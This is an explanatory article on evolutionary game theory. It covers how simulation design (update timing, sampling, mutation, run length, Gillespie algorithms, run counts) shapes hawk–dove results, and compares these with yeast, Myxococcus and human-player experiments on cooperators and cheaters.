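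A population's composition also affects how it responds to change. If the resource becomes more valuable, a population of hawks and doves can adjust immediately, because hawks then reproduce faster than doves. A population of identical mixers has no variation for selection to act on, so it cannot adjust until mutants that play hawk more often appear. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a related effect in that game, where random drift among equally successful strategies can let in a strategy that could not have invaded before.

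A simulation can distinguish a population of hawks and doves from a population of mixers by recording each individual's strategy. An observer who sees only behaviour would need to watch the same individuals repeatedly, because a hawk or a dove behaves the same way every time, whereas a mixer sometimes attacks and sometimes retreats.

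## How the design of a simulation shapes its answer

Simulating hawks and doves requires choices that the game doesn't specify, such as how many contests take place before individuals reproduce and when to stop the run. Some of these choices can destroy a mix that would otherwise last, while others can make a mix look stable when chance will soon end it. The Fogels' dispute with Ficici and Pollack was about the selection rule and self-play, but several other choices matter as much.

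### Updating together or one at a time

Suppose the replicator equation predicts 20% hawks, and a population of 100 starts with 30. Anyone who revises their strategy adopts whichever one currently earns more, which at the start is dove. If everyone revises at once, the whole population becomes doves in one step and, without mutation, stays that way. If one random individual revises at a time, the number of hawks falls to about 20 and stays there, because hawks earn more when they are rarer than that.

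Gentler rules can also overshoot if the steps are large. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three rules for an infinite population that all become the replicator equation as the steps shrink. When strategies reproduce in separate generations, the population approaches the predicted mix however large the steps are. Large steps can prevent this under a rule from learning theory that multiplies each strategy's share by an exponential function of its payoff. For the hawk–dove game with $V = 2$ and $C = 10$, that rule stops converging when a step is longer than 2.5 units of time. With steps of 4 units, the share of hawks goes from 25% to 11%, 43%, 0.8% and then 26%. An infinite population can recover from 0.8%, but in a population of 100 that is less than one hawk.

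The third rule is imitation, in which individuals copy others who earn more. Under this rule, the population can overshoot the predicted mix when that mix is between one third and two thirds, and can become chaotic when it is between about 44% and 56%, but both require very large steps. If each individual compares itself with only one other per step, the size of the steps is limited because the chance of copying cannot exceed 100%. The formulas then imply that the population never overshoots.

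In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May reported that cooperators could survive on a grid when all players updated their strategies at the same time. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance then found a case in which cooperation disappeared when players updated one at a time. Roca and colleagues compared the two kinds of updating in many games and concluded that such cases are exceptions. The timing made almost no difference when players imitated in proportion to payoff differences. It mattered mainly in some snowdrift games when each player copied its best-earning neighbour.

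### Payoffs from a few encounters

The replicator equation uses average payoffs, but a simulation may let individuals reproduce after only a few encounters. Roca and colleagues varied the number of encounters between reproductions in a Moran process. In their snowdrift game, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0.01 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 0.2 and the defector earns 1.8. For these payoffs, the replicator equation predicts about 19% cooperators.

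With 100 encounters per reproduction, a population of 100 stayed around this mix for an extremely long time. With one encounter, it soon lost its cooperators. Only the two players who have just met have any payoff, so only they can reproduce. If they use the same strategy, that strategy reproduces whatever it earned. If they differ, the defector reproduces nine times in ten. In a large population with a share $x$ of cooperators, the chance that a cooperator reproduces is therefore

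$$x^2 + 0.2\,x(1-x),$$

which is below $x$ at every mix. The coexistence game has in effect become a dominance game, and two of its four payoffs no longer matter.

The number of encounters needed to match the replicator equation depends on the game. Ten were enough in a game where cooperation is always the better choice, but a coordination game needed about 100. Adding a baseline fitness, so that players who had not met anyone could also reproduce, gave qualitatively the same results.

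Agreement with the prediction can also be a coincidence. In the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Expected Dynamics of an Imitation Model in the Hawk-Dove Game*, everyone has one random encounter, and then one player compares payoffs with another and copies the other's strategy if it earned more. A hawk earns 3 against a dove and 0 against a hawk, while a dove earns 2 against a dove and 1 against a hawk. Both the replicator equation and a calculation for this rule predict 50% hawks. But if a hawk earned 4 against a dove, the replicator prediction would rise to 67%, while the rule would still lead to 50%, because it depends only on which payoff is higher. The demonstration avoids confusing the two predictions by plotting each run against the path expected under its own rule.

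Sample size can change the result even when the program uses the replicator equation itself. *Discrete Event Population Updates* estimates payoffs by simulating customers in a queue. With 20,000 customers per estimate, the first strategy settled at 55.6% of the population, but with 200 it settled at 50.0%. Random error alone would be more likely to scatter the result than to hold it at a wrong value, so the short simulations may also be biased, perhaps because each starts with an empty queue.

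### Mutation and the length of the run

In *Evolutionary dynamics of Hawk-Dove*, a worked example for the Python library EGTtools, a hawk earns −0.5 against a hawk and 2 against a dove, and a dove always earns 0. The replicator equation predicts 80% hawks. For a population of 100 under the pairwise-comparison rule with a selection strength of 1, the program reports that without mutation the population consists entirely of hawks 100% of the time. With a mutation rate of one in a thousand, the program gives a probability for every possible number of hawks. By a rough calculation, the population then contains both strategies more than 90% of the time.

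The first result comes from a shortcut that assumes each mutant takes over or disappears before the next one arrives, so it includes only populations with a single strategy. EGTtools warns that this assumption is unreasonable for games with a stable mix. The shortcut also leaves out how long a strategy takes to disappear. By the standard formulas, a population that starts with 80 hawks takes about 700 generations on average to lose its doves.

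The result therefore depends on how long the simulation runs. Selection corrects most of a small deviation from the predicted mix in about five generations, and in this example about 93% of populations would still have both strategies after 50 generations, so a run of that length can test whether the population stays near the mix. After 5,000 generations, fewer than one in a thousand populations would still have both, so the longer run tests which strategy eventually wins.

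If mutants take on strategies at random, mutation pulls every population toward equal numbers of each strategy. A high mutation rate can therefore produce a mix even in a dominance game, where selection alone would leave only one strategy.

*Discrete Event Population Updates* compares two versions of its method, both without mutation. The version based on the replicator equation kept both strategies, but the version based on the Moran process tended to end with one. The paper suggests that the second version reached an absorbing state. That is plausible, because chance alone would remove a strategy from a population of 150 in about 100 generations on average, and a run of 80,000 customers, with one replacement per customer, lasts about 530 generations. But the survivor was always the strategy that the replicator equation predicts to be slightly rarer, which chance does not obviously explain.

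### Averages that hide the outcomes

In another experiment in *Discrete Event Population Updates*, people use six strategies to find a seat in a four-floor library. Of eight runs with 500 individuals, some ended with one strategy, some with another and some with a mixture. On average over the runs, two strategies each had a share of about a third, which could easily be mistaken for a stable mix.

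Leaving out failed runs can make a prediction look better than it is. Suppose that, of 100 runs of a hawk–dove simulation, 70 end with 250 hawks and 750 doves, 20 with 1,000 doves and no hawks, and 10 with no survivors. The hawk share is 25% in the populations that kept both strategies, but about 19% in all the surviving populations combined. The average number of hawks over all 100 runs is 175. A reader given only these three figures could not tell that 30 runs lost one or both strategies.

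### The Gillespie algorithm

How long a mix lasts also depends on whether the simulation lets the population size change. In *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?*, Schenk, Schulenburg and Traulsen (2020) used the same verbal description of hosts and parasites to build models with fixed and changing population sizes. Populations lost their first genetic type sooner when their size could change. The models also differed in how individuals competed, so population size was not the only cause.

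A standard way to simulate a population of changing size is the Gillespie algorithm, named after the physicist Daniel Gillespie, who proposed it for chemical reactions in 1976. David Kendall had already used an equivalent method for births and deaths in 1950. Take the earlier hawk–dove example from the model of Huang and colleagues, with the same payoffs. Each individual gives birth at rate 0.6 and dies of background causes at rate 0.1, and the scale $M$ is 100. If the population has 30 doves and 10 hawks, the possible events are:

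| event | rate | chance of being next |
|---|---|---|
| a dove is born | 18 | 40% |
| a hawk is born | 6 | 13% |
| a dove dies of background causes | 3 | 7% |
| a hawk dies of background causes | 1 | 2% |
| a dove dies in competition | 12.7 | 28% |
| a hawk dies in competition | 4.2 | 9% |

The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Add up the rates. Here the total $R$ is 44.9 events per unit of time.
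2. Draw a random number $u_1$ between 0 and 1, and move the clock forward by $-\ln(u_1)/R$. If $u_1 = 0.3$, the next event happens after 0.027 units of time.
3. Draw a second random number $u_2$, and go down the list, adding up the rates, until the sum reaches $u_2R$. If $u_2 = 0.7$, this is 31.4, which falls within the fifth event, so a dove dies in competition.
4. Change the numbers. There are now 29 doves and 10 hawks.
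5. Recalculate all the rates and repeat, until the population is gone or the run reaches its time limit.

*A modified Next Reaction Method for simulating chemical systems* (2007) explains that one of the two random numbers determines when the next event occurs and the other determines which event it is.

A simulation must calculate competition rates from pairs of different individuals. In *A practical guide to stochastic simulations of reaction-diffusion processes* (2007), the rate at which two molecules of the same kind react is proportional to $A(A-1)$, where $A$ is their number, so no molecule reacts with itself. The table follows this rule, with the 30 doves competing with each other at a rate of $30 \times 29/100$. Huang and colleagues use the square of the number instead. This gives almost the same rate in a large population, but it lets the last dove die in competition with itself.

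Separate rates for births and deaths also let a researcher change the noise without changing the average growth. *The effects of demographic stochasticity and parameter uncertainty* keeps net growth at 1 per day while raising the birth rate from 1 to 5.5 and the death rate from 0 to 4.5. By the formula from Fowler used above, the chance that a single founder's descendants die out would rise from 0% to 82%.

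Many programs instead advance the clock in fixed steps and check whether each event happens in each step. Masuda and Vestergaard (2021) advise against this in *Gillespie algorithms for stochastic multiagent dynamics in populations and networks*. Fixed steps are only approximate, and the order of the checks can change the result. If a program checks background deaths before competition, a hawk can die before it can kill a dove in the same step. The Gillespie algorithm reproduces the model's probabilities exactly, as long as the rates stay constant between events.

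Fixed steps also make it easy to confuse rates with probabilities. Suppose a quarter of the birds die each day, and a programmer who wants hourly steps divides the 25% by 24. Only about 22% of the birds would then die in a day, because each hour's deaths leave fewer birds at risk in the next. Masuda and Vestergaard recommend that researchers who use fixed steps repeat the simulation with steps half as long and check that the results do not noticeably change.

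### Testing the prediction

Before running a simulation, a researcher should calculate the expected result for its actual rules and population size. *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games* does this for hawks and doves that move between 100 patches. With $V = 4$ and $C = 6$, the predicted mix is two-thirds hawks, and the crowding rule implies about 444 hawks and 222 doves in each patch. The simulation could therefore match the predicted ratio but not the predicted totals. For a small population, the expected result should include the correction for self-play, which moves the balance point from 80 hawks to 80.2 in the EGTtools example.

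If the population is small enough, exact calculation can replace repeated runs. With two strategies and a fixed size of 100, a population has 101 possible states, and a Markov chain gives the probability of each one at any time. When the size can vary, the program must track the number of individuals using each strategy. With at most 50 individuals there are 1,326 combinations, which are still easy to handle. With Lu's ceiling of 1,000 there are 501,501, and simulation is usually more practical. An exact calculation for a smaller version of the model can still reveal errors in the simulation code.

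The results should list how many runs ended with both strategies, with only hawks, with only doves and with no survivors, because losing the hawks and losing the whole population have different causes and often need different remedies. The spread of the final shares also matters when both strategies survive, because an average of 25% could come from populations that all stay near 25% or from populations that swing between 5% and 45%.

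The size and the mix of the starting population need separate tests. Increasing the size while keeping the mix constant shows whether a failure to reach the predicted mix depends on the number of founders. Changing the mix while keeping the size constant can reveal more than one stable outcome. In the library example in *Discrete Event Population Updates*, one strategy took over when all strategies started with equal shares but died out when it started with 2% of the population.

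The definition of failure can also decide the result. Under Lu's threshold of 100 birds per species, a stable community with a ceiling of 500 would fail, because it would have only about 94 hawks after the day's deaths. A threshold set as a fraction of the predicted number would avoid this. If the conclusion changes when that fraction moves from 10% to 50%, the simulation is inconclusive.

### What 30 runs can show

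Lu ran each combination of growth rate and starting mix 30 times. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the observed failure rate in $n$ runs has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and 30 runs, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. The table gives the exact 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate for each result.

| failures in 30 runs | observed rate | plausible true rate |
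|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–12% |
| 1 | 3% | 0.1–17% |
| 3 | 10% | 2–27% |
| 15 | 50% | 31–69% |

Thirty successes in a row are therefore weak evidence that a community is safe. If 5% of communities failed, 30 runs would contain no failures about a fifth of the time. If 1% failed, this would happen about three-quarters of the time.

A simulation needs roughly 140 runs to estimate a failure rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points, and about 3,500 to estimate it to within 1 point. *Discrete Event Population Updates* used 2,000 trials, enough to estimate fixation probabilities to within about 2 points. Huang and colleagues used 100,000 runs for their extinction curves, enough to measure even a 1% risk reliably.

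Lu's 2,700 combinations total 81,000 runs, so the overall map is more reliable than any single point on it. A hundred neighbouring combinations contain 3,000 runs, and if the risk changes smoothly across them, a curve fitted to all of them could locate the boundary much more precisely than separate estimates could.

### Current software

EGTtools combines several of these checks. It finds the resting points of the replicator equation and their stability, calculates payoffs without self-play, and computes exact long-run probabilities for a finite population. Its documentation recommends replacing an older Python class with a faster C++ class that avoids loss of precision in extreme cases. Chalub and Souza found that rounding errors can change which strategy appears to win.

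A harder problem arises when payoffs have no formula and a program has to estimate them by simulation. The usual approach runs a complete simulation for the current mix, changes the mix slightly and starts again. *Discrete Event Population Updates*, from June 2026, replaces this with one long discrete-event simulation, a type of program that jumps from one scheduled event to the next. Each time a customer leaves the queue, the program updates its estimate of the cost of that customer's strategy:

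$$\text{new estimate} = \alpha \times \text{latest cost} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{old estimate}.$$

The simulation converts the cost into a payoff and immediately adjusts the mix, so later customers choose strategies according to the new shares. The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how quickly old information fades. It needs to fade because costs change with the mix.

In the paper's main comparison, the usual approach needed a median of 875,000 simulated customers to reach a given precision, while the new method needed 20,000. Depending on the precision required, the new method needed 25 to 50 times fewer customers. But the paper measures precision by how close the calculated rate of change is to zero. The rate is also zero when one strategy has taken over, and it can briefly approach zero by chance, so a rate near zero is not enough to show that the population has reached the right mix.

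A test on a queue with a known solution provides better evidence. Customers join this queue only if the line is no longer than a certain limit, and the best limit in theory is 30. The program started with 40 possible limits between 2 and 80, and its population converged on 30.

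## Tests with microbes and human players

Researchers choose how payoffs affect births, deaths and changes of strategy in a simulation, but in a living population these rules depend on biology or human choice, and researchers may know them only roughly. Microbes are convenient to test because they pass through dozens of generations within days. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* points out that their communities can also grow from a few cells to billions, so experimenters can watch population size and the mix of strategies change together. Human players can change strategy within seconds, and an experimenter can set their payoffs exactly. Both kinds of experiment have produced stable mixes, but only the microbes have also lost a strategy or died out.

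### Yeast that feeds its neighbours

Baker's yeast grows best on the simple sugars glucose and fructose. If it finds only sucrose (table sugar), it can make an enzyme, invertase, that splits sucrose into those two. The reaction takes place near the cell wall, and the cell that made the enzyme captures only about 1% of the resulting sugar, while the rest drifts away to other cells. Because making the enzyme uses up a cell's resources, biologists treat it as cooperation and call a cell that lives on the sugar without making the enzyme a cheater.

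Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden grew cooperators together with cheaters in 2009. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* reports that in most cases the two strains settled at an equilibrium with both present, as theory predicts for the snowdrift game. The 1% of glucose that cooperators keep for themselves helps explain why. When cooperators are rare, there is hardly any free glucose, so even this small private supply is an advantage. When they are common, glucose is plentiful for everyone, and cheaters have the advantage because they don't use resources to make the enzyme.

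Experiments of this kind used to start every growth cycle at the same cell density, which ruled out collapse, just as a program does when it refills the population each generation. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, let the density vary. They grew yeast in wells of 200 microlitres and after 23.5 hours diluted each culture 667-fold in fresh medium. A population therefore had to double more than nine times a day to keep its size. The two strains glowed in different colours, so a machine could count them separately.

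Populations of only cooperators either collapsed or quickly reached a stable size, depending on how many cells they started with. Sparse cells cannot build up enough glucose to grow fast, so a small population shrinks further with every dilution. This is an Allee effect, like the one in Křivan and colleagues' model.

Sanchez and Gore then started 60 mixed cultures with different densities and shares of cooperators, and followed them for five days, or about 50 generations. A boundary in starting density and cooperator share separated the cultures that survived from those that died out. Cultures that started with a high density and enough cooperators survived and moved toward about 57,800 cells per microlitre, of which 8.6% were cooperators. The same starting share could lead to either outcome, depending on the density.

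The surviving cultures approached the equilibrium in a spiral. When cooperators are numerous, glucose is plentiful and cheaters grow faster than cooperators. The cooperators' share falls until glucose becomes scarce and growth slows. In the sparser population, cooperators grow faster than cheaters, so their share rises and the density recovers. Sanchez and Gore saw the spiral only when they plotted population size against the cooperators' share, because each seemed to change erratically when plotted separately. A second set of 60 cultures, started near the equilibrium and followed for eight days, confirmed the pattern.

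In the cultures that collapsed, the share of cooperators rose as the cells disappeared. Selection favoured cooperation, but it spread too slowly to save the population. Lu's shrinking communities have the same problem, as the birds die out while their share of hawks approaches 25%.

### The same number of cells, a different outcome

Healthy populations survived invasion by cheaters in these experiments. A population of cooperators at its stable size is on the side of the line where populations survive, so when cheaters invade, it moves to the mixed equilibrium. The mixed cultures had only about 3% fewer cells than the pure ones, so measuring population size alone would have made the cheaters look nearly harmless.

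Sanchez and Gore found otherwise when they subjected cultures to a sudden shock. On the third day, they diluted six cultures of each kind 32,000-fold, then returned to the usual 667-fold dilution. The cell numbers in the table are calculated from the densities they report.

| | cooperators only | cooperators and cheaters |
|---|---|---|
| cells before the shock | 11.9 million | 11.6 million |
| cells after the shock | about 370 | about 360 |
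| cooperators after the shock | about 370 | about 30 |
| cultures that recovered | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Both kinds of culture restarted with almost the same number of cells, but the mixed ones had too few cooperators to produce the glucose they all needed. None of the six mixed cultures survived, but with so small a sample, that is compatible with a true survival rate of up to 46%. The contrast between the two kinds is still convincing. If they had been equally resilient and six of the twelve cultures had survived, all six survivors would be of the same kind in only about one in 460 experiments.

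Sanchez and Gore repeated the test at ten shock strengths and found that pure cultures could withstand a shock about five times as strong as mixed cultures. The difference in cooperator numbers was larger, with about twelve times as many in the pure cultures. The mixed cultures may have made up part of this shortfall because cooperators outgrow cheaters while a population is sparse.

The speed of a permanent change also mattered. When the daily dilution jumped from 667-fold to 1,739-fold, all six pure cultures survived but only one of six mixed cultures did. When it rose in two steps, with ten days at 1,333-fold in between, all six mixed cultures survived. This is probably because stronger dilution keeps a culture sparse for longer each day, which favours cooperators, so their share could rise enough during the intermediate stage for the population to survive the next step. A sudden change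 can therefore kill a population whose mix suited the old conditions, even if it could have survived the new ones with a different mix.

Chance had little effect on these results. An ordinary dilution of a mixed culture leaves about 17,000 cells, including roughly 1,500 cooperators, and random sampling of that many cells changes the cooperators' share by only about 0.2 percentage points. The cultures collapsed because they grew too slowly when sparse, and they would also have collapsed in a larger well at the same density.

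### Cheaters that need a lift

In a yeast experiment published in October 2026, cheaters depend on physical contact with cooperators. Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026), in *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, used two strains of a yeast species found in dairy products. The cooperators, called Snowflake, form clusters that sink quickly but grow slowly. The cheaters, called Co-Uni, are single cells that grow faster and stay afloat unless they stick to a cluster, which then carries them down.

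All cultures began with equal volumes of the two strains. Every day for 15 days, or about 60 generations, the experimenters let a sample of each culture settle for seven minutes and transferred only the cells at the bottom. They ran five cultures at each of four densities, from full strength down to a quarter, and excluded one culture because of contamination.

Co-Uni declined relative to Snowflake at every density, and fastest at the lowest. The slope that Zorrilla González and Travisano report implies that, after 15 days, the ratio of the strains differs about tenfold between full and quarter density. A separate settling test supported their explanation. More Co-Uni cells reached the bottom at higher densities, while Snowflake clusters settled equally well at all densities. Because of dilution, the low-density cultures also had to grow more before the next transfer. That should have helped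 Co-Uni, the faster-growing cheater, so it is unlikely to explain why Co-Uni did worse at low density.

This is good evidence that density changes the payoffs, but weaker evidence for a stable mix. The equilibria in the paper are extrapolations from curves fitted to the decline, and Zorrilla González and Travisano call them heuristic projections. In a coexistence game, a strategy must also increase when it is rare. A test would start some cultures with very few cheaters, but here every culture started with the same mix. The ratios are also hard to compare with shares in a model, because the experimenters counted each cluster as one individual, however many cells it contained.

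### Bacteria that cannot make spores alone

When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body, where a small minority turn into tough spores. The rest die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants make few spores by themselves but more than their share when mixed with normal (wild-type) bacteria.

A rare cheater can have a very large advantage. In *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development*, the experimenters mixed one cheater cell with every 99 wild-type cells and starved the mixture. The cheaters produced about 25% of the surviving spores, so each cheater cell left about 33 times as many spores as a wild-type cell. If that advantage stayed the same and growth between famines did not change the proportions of the two types, cheaters would make up about 92% of the population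 after one more famine.

At that point there might not be enough wild-type cells left to exploit. Hoang, Franklin and colleagues (2024) studied a different mutant, which lacks a signal that cells exchange at close range, in *Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development*. This mutant also produced more than its share of spores, but only when the starting mixture contained enough wild-type cells. That is the pattern of a coexistence game, but with an advantage this large, a population could go from below the equilibrium share of cheaters to above it in a single famine, and then make hardly any spores in the next.

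Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer tested what happens over repeated famines in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites* (2003). They mixed cheaters with the wild type, starved the mixtures, let the surviving spores germinate and multiply, and then starved them again. After each stage they counted both strains. The results differed between cheater strains:

- Some cheaters persisted at high frequencies and hardly affected the size of the total population.
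- Others persisted after a severe disruption of the whole population.
- Some cheaters caused their own extinction, and the wild type survived.
- In other cases the entire population died out.

The loss of the cheaters resembles the runs of Lu's simulation that ended with only doves. A strain that cannot make spores by itself needs partners in every famine, but surviving wild-type cells can recover alone. A population therefore recovers from a crash if any wild-type spores remain, and otherwise goes extinct. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* cites several later laboratory experiments in which cheaters increased rapidly, and large crashes and even extinction sometimes followed.

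Small genetic differences can change the payoffs. The 25% result came from mixing the cheater with a wild-type strain. When the experimenters used partners with a mutation in the gene *rpoB*, the cheater's large advantage disappeared. A payoff table measured with one pair of strains may therefore fail to predict what happens after either strain evolves.

A population crash can also help cooperators. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) engineered bacteria that share a substance they need to survive a lethal stress. Their theory and experiments indicate that when cheaters make the population collapse, the collapse can rescue cooperation if the bacteria live in separated spaces. This is probably because small groups with more cooperators outgrow the rest, as in Melbinger and colleagues' model.

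### Hawks and doves for two minutes

The closest human test of the hawk–dove prediction is by Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*. They held eight sessions with students, twelve in seven of the sessions and ten in the other. The payoffs, which became money at the end, were:

| | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| hawk | 0 | 15 |
| dove | 3 | 9 |

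These are the standard payoffs with $V = 12$ and $C = 18$, plus 3 in every cell, so the predicted mix is two-thirds hawks. The students saw the strategies labeled only "A" and "B". Each session had 20 periods of 120 seconds. A computer gave every player a random action at the start of each period, and players could then switch as often as they liked. Each player's screen continuously showed their own earnings and the average choice and earnings of their opponents.

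For half the periods, everyone in the room played against everyone else. For the other half, the computer split the players into two equal groups, and each player faced only the members of the other group. Nobody told the players which arrangement was in use, and half the sessions used the reverse order.

This hidden change should have a large effect. Suppose slightly more than two-thirds of the first group play hawk, and slightly less than two-thirds of the second. Members of the first group then earn more as hawks, and members of the second earn more as doves. Each group's response strengthens the other's incentive, so the replicator equation predicts that the first group will become all hawks and the second all doves. A single population has no second group to specialise against, so its mix should return to two-thirds hawks.

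The table compares these predictions with Oprea and colleagues' end-of-period estimates, which are based on 80 periods of each arrangement. The gap is the difference in hawk share between the two groups. In the one-population periods the division into groups was arbitrary, so the predicted gap reflects only random differences.

| | one population | two populations |
|---|---|---|
| hawks, predicted | 67% | 50% |
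| hawks, estimated | 69% | 58% |
| gap, predicted | 21 points | 100 points |
| gap, estimated | 23 points | 60 points |

In the one-population periods, the average share of hawks rose from about half to two-thirds within a few seconds and stayed near that level. Together, the players earned about 55% of the maximum possible, close to the predicted 56%, and everyone would have earned more if all had played dove.

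With two populations, the groups were still separating when the experiment ended. The estimates imply that about 88% of the more hawkish group and 28% of the other played hawk at the end. The combined share of 58% does not show this split and looks like only a modest deviation from the one-population result. Players earned more in total than before, about 77% of the maximum, but their earnings were much less equal.

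The same people played both versions with the same payoffs and the same screen, so a general taste for aggression or caution cannot explain the difference. Human motives may still have had a smaller effect. At the start of the two-population periods, hawk play jumped higher than the theory can easily explain, and Oprea and colleagues suggest that the groups were briefly carrying on a vendetta.

### How the players found the mix

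Earlier experiments had less clear results. Daniel Friedman, one of the three researchers, had reported in 1996 on games that players repeated 10 to 16 times, all choosing at once. The group came within two players of the predicted mix in almost seven-eighths of the one-population hawk–dove cases, but within one player in less than a third. In another study, with a larger game and up to 70 repetitions, a single population showed no sign of converging. Continuous play gave the 2011 groups many more chances to adjust. It also let players move one at a time, which makes overshooting less likely.

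The match at two-thirds suggests that the players compared their own options rather than copying higher earners. With the correction for self-play, a group of twelve with these payoffs balances at nine hawks, or 75%. Each hawk then faces 8 hawks among its 11 opponents and earns about 4.1, the same as a dove, so players who copied higher earners would have no reason to change. But a hawk who switched to dove would face the same opponents and earn about 4.6. Oprea and colleagues show that if players compare their own options in this way, eight hawks, or two-thirds, is the only stable number in a group of twelve.

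The estimated share of 69% corresponds to 8.3 hawks, closer to eight than to nine. This suggests that players were responding to their own possible payoffs more than copying each other. The evidence isn't conclusive, because players who sometimes choose at random would also pull the share below 75%.

Individual choices were less precise than the averages. At any given moment in the one-population periods, only about 60% of players were using the strategy that paid more. They had little to gain by switching once the mix had settled, because the two strategies then paid almost the same. Most players also tended to specialise, so the stable mix came largely from some people favouring hawk and others favouring dove. Few players mixed the two strategies themselves by playing hawk two-thirds of the time.

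The random starting actions tested whether initial conditions mattered. In the one-population periods, the average returned to two-thirds. In the two-population periods, the start could change which group became the hawks. The outcome of interest is whether the groups ended in the same roles as in the period before:

| random start | ended in the same roles as before |
|---|---|
| groups on opposite sides of two-thirds, in their old roles | 17 of 19 |
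| groups on opposite sides of two-thirds, with roles reversed | 9 of 20 |
| both groups on the same side of two-thirds | 16 of 19 |

A clear reversal at the start undid the old pattern about half the time. When the start did not clearly favour either arrangement, the groups usually returned to their old roles, so the outcome depended on the players' history as well as the current mix.

Groups rarely started with extreme mixes. With twelve players each choosing an action at random, the chance of starting with at most one hawk or at most one dove is about 0.6%, so the expected number of such starts over 80 one-population periods is less than one. The experiment therefore shows recovery from moderate imbalances, such as half hawks instead of two-thirds, but not how quickly a group would leave a state with a single hawk.

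### What players can do that microbes cannot

Twelve players who all play dove would probably not keep doing so for long, because each can see on the screen that a hawk among doves earns 15 instead of 9, and can switch with one click. A state with only one strategy is therefore not absorbing for people who know all the options, though it would be if they could learn strategies only by copying others in the room. A yeast culture that has lost its cooperators, by contrast, cannot regain them without a mutation or newcomers.

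Low payoffs also had different consequences for the human players and the yeast. Oprea and colleagues' players lost almost half of their possible earnings at the predicted mix, but the group still had twelve people at the end of the period. In the yeast, slow growth left fewer cells for the next day, and this changed which strain had the advantage. The human experiment resembles the simulations with a fixed population size, so its success does not show that a population would survive at the predicted mix.

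Oprea and colleagues tested the predicted number more strictly, because they chose the payoffs, calculated a share of two-thirds in advance, and then measured the actual share. Sanchez and Gore had measured how yeast growth depends on density under somewhat different conditions, and they warn that the fitted values do not carry over directly to the main experiments. Their model was a simplified description of growth, though it correctly predicted a dividing line and a spiral. The 8.6% is therefore a measurement of where the yeast settled, and the results match the theory mainly in the shape of the paths.

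Microbes can also change their behaviour without changing their genes. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* stresses that cells adjust their production of shared substances to their surroundings. A cell that carries the gene for cooperation may at times contribute little, so the share of cooperators in a culture can overstate how much cooperation there is. Similarly, the number of mixers in a population does not show how often they play hawk.

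Neither kind of experiment has tested the exact results on how long chance takes to remove a strategy from a coexistence game. The yeast cultures held more than ten million cells, and the students could always return to a strategy they had dropped. The *Pseudomonas* cultures described earlier started from a few cells, but their two strains grew about equally well, so selection was not maintaining a mix of the two.

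Growing Sanchez and Gore's yeast in much smaller volumes could provide the missing test. In a 0.4-microlitre droplet at the same equilibrium density, a 667-fold dilution would carry over about 35 cells, of which only three on average would be cooperators. About one droplet in twenty would receive no cooperators at the first dilution. The cheaters in that droplet would have no new glucose and would probably die out within days, while a 200-microlitre culture with the same density and mix would survive.
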